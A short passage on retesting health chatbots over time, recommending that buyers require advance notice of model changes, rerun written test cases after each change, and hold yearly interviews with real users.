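The test also needs repeating, because a company can replace the model behind its chatbot overnight, and results from March may not hold in June. *Testing the Black Box* (2026) lists five obstacles to independent testing of health chatbots, including changes over time and the difficulty of imitating different users. A buyer could require in the contract that the company announce model changes in advance, and could rerun the written cases each time. The interviews with real users are slower and more expensive, but once a year would probably be enough unless results on the written cases changed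 suddenly.
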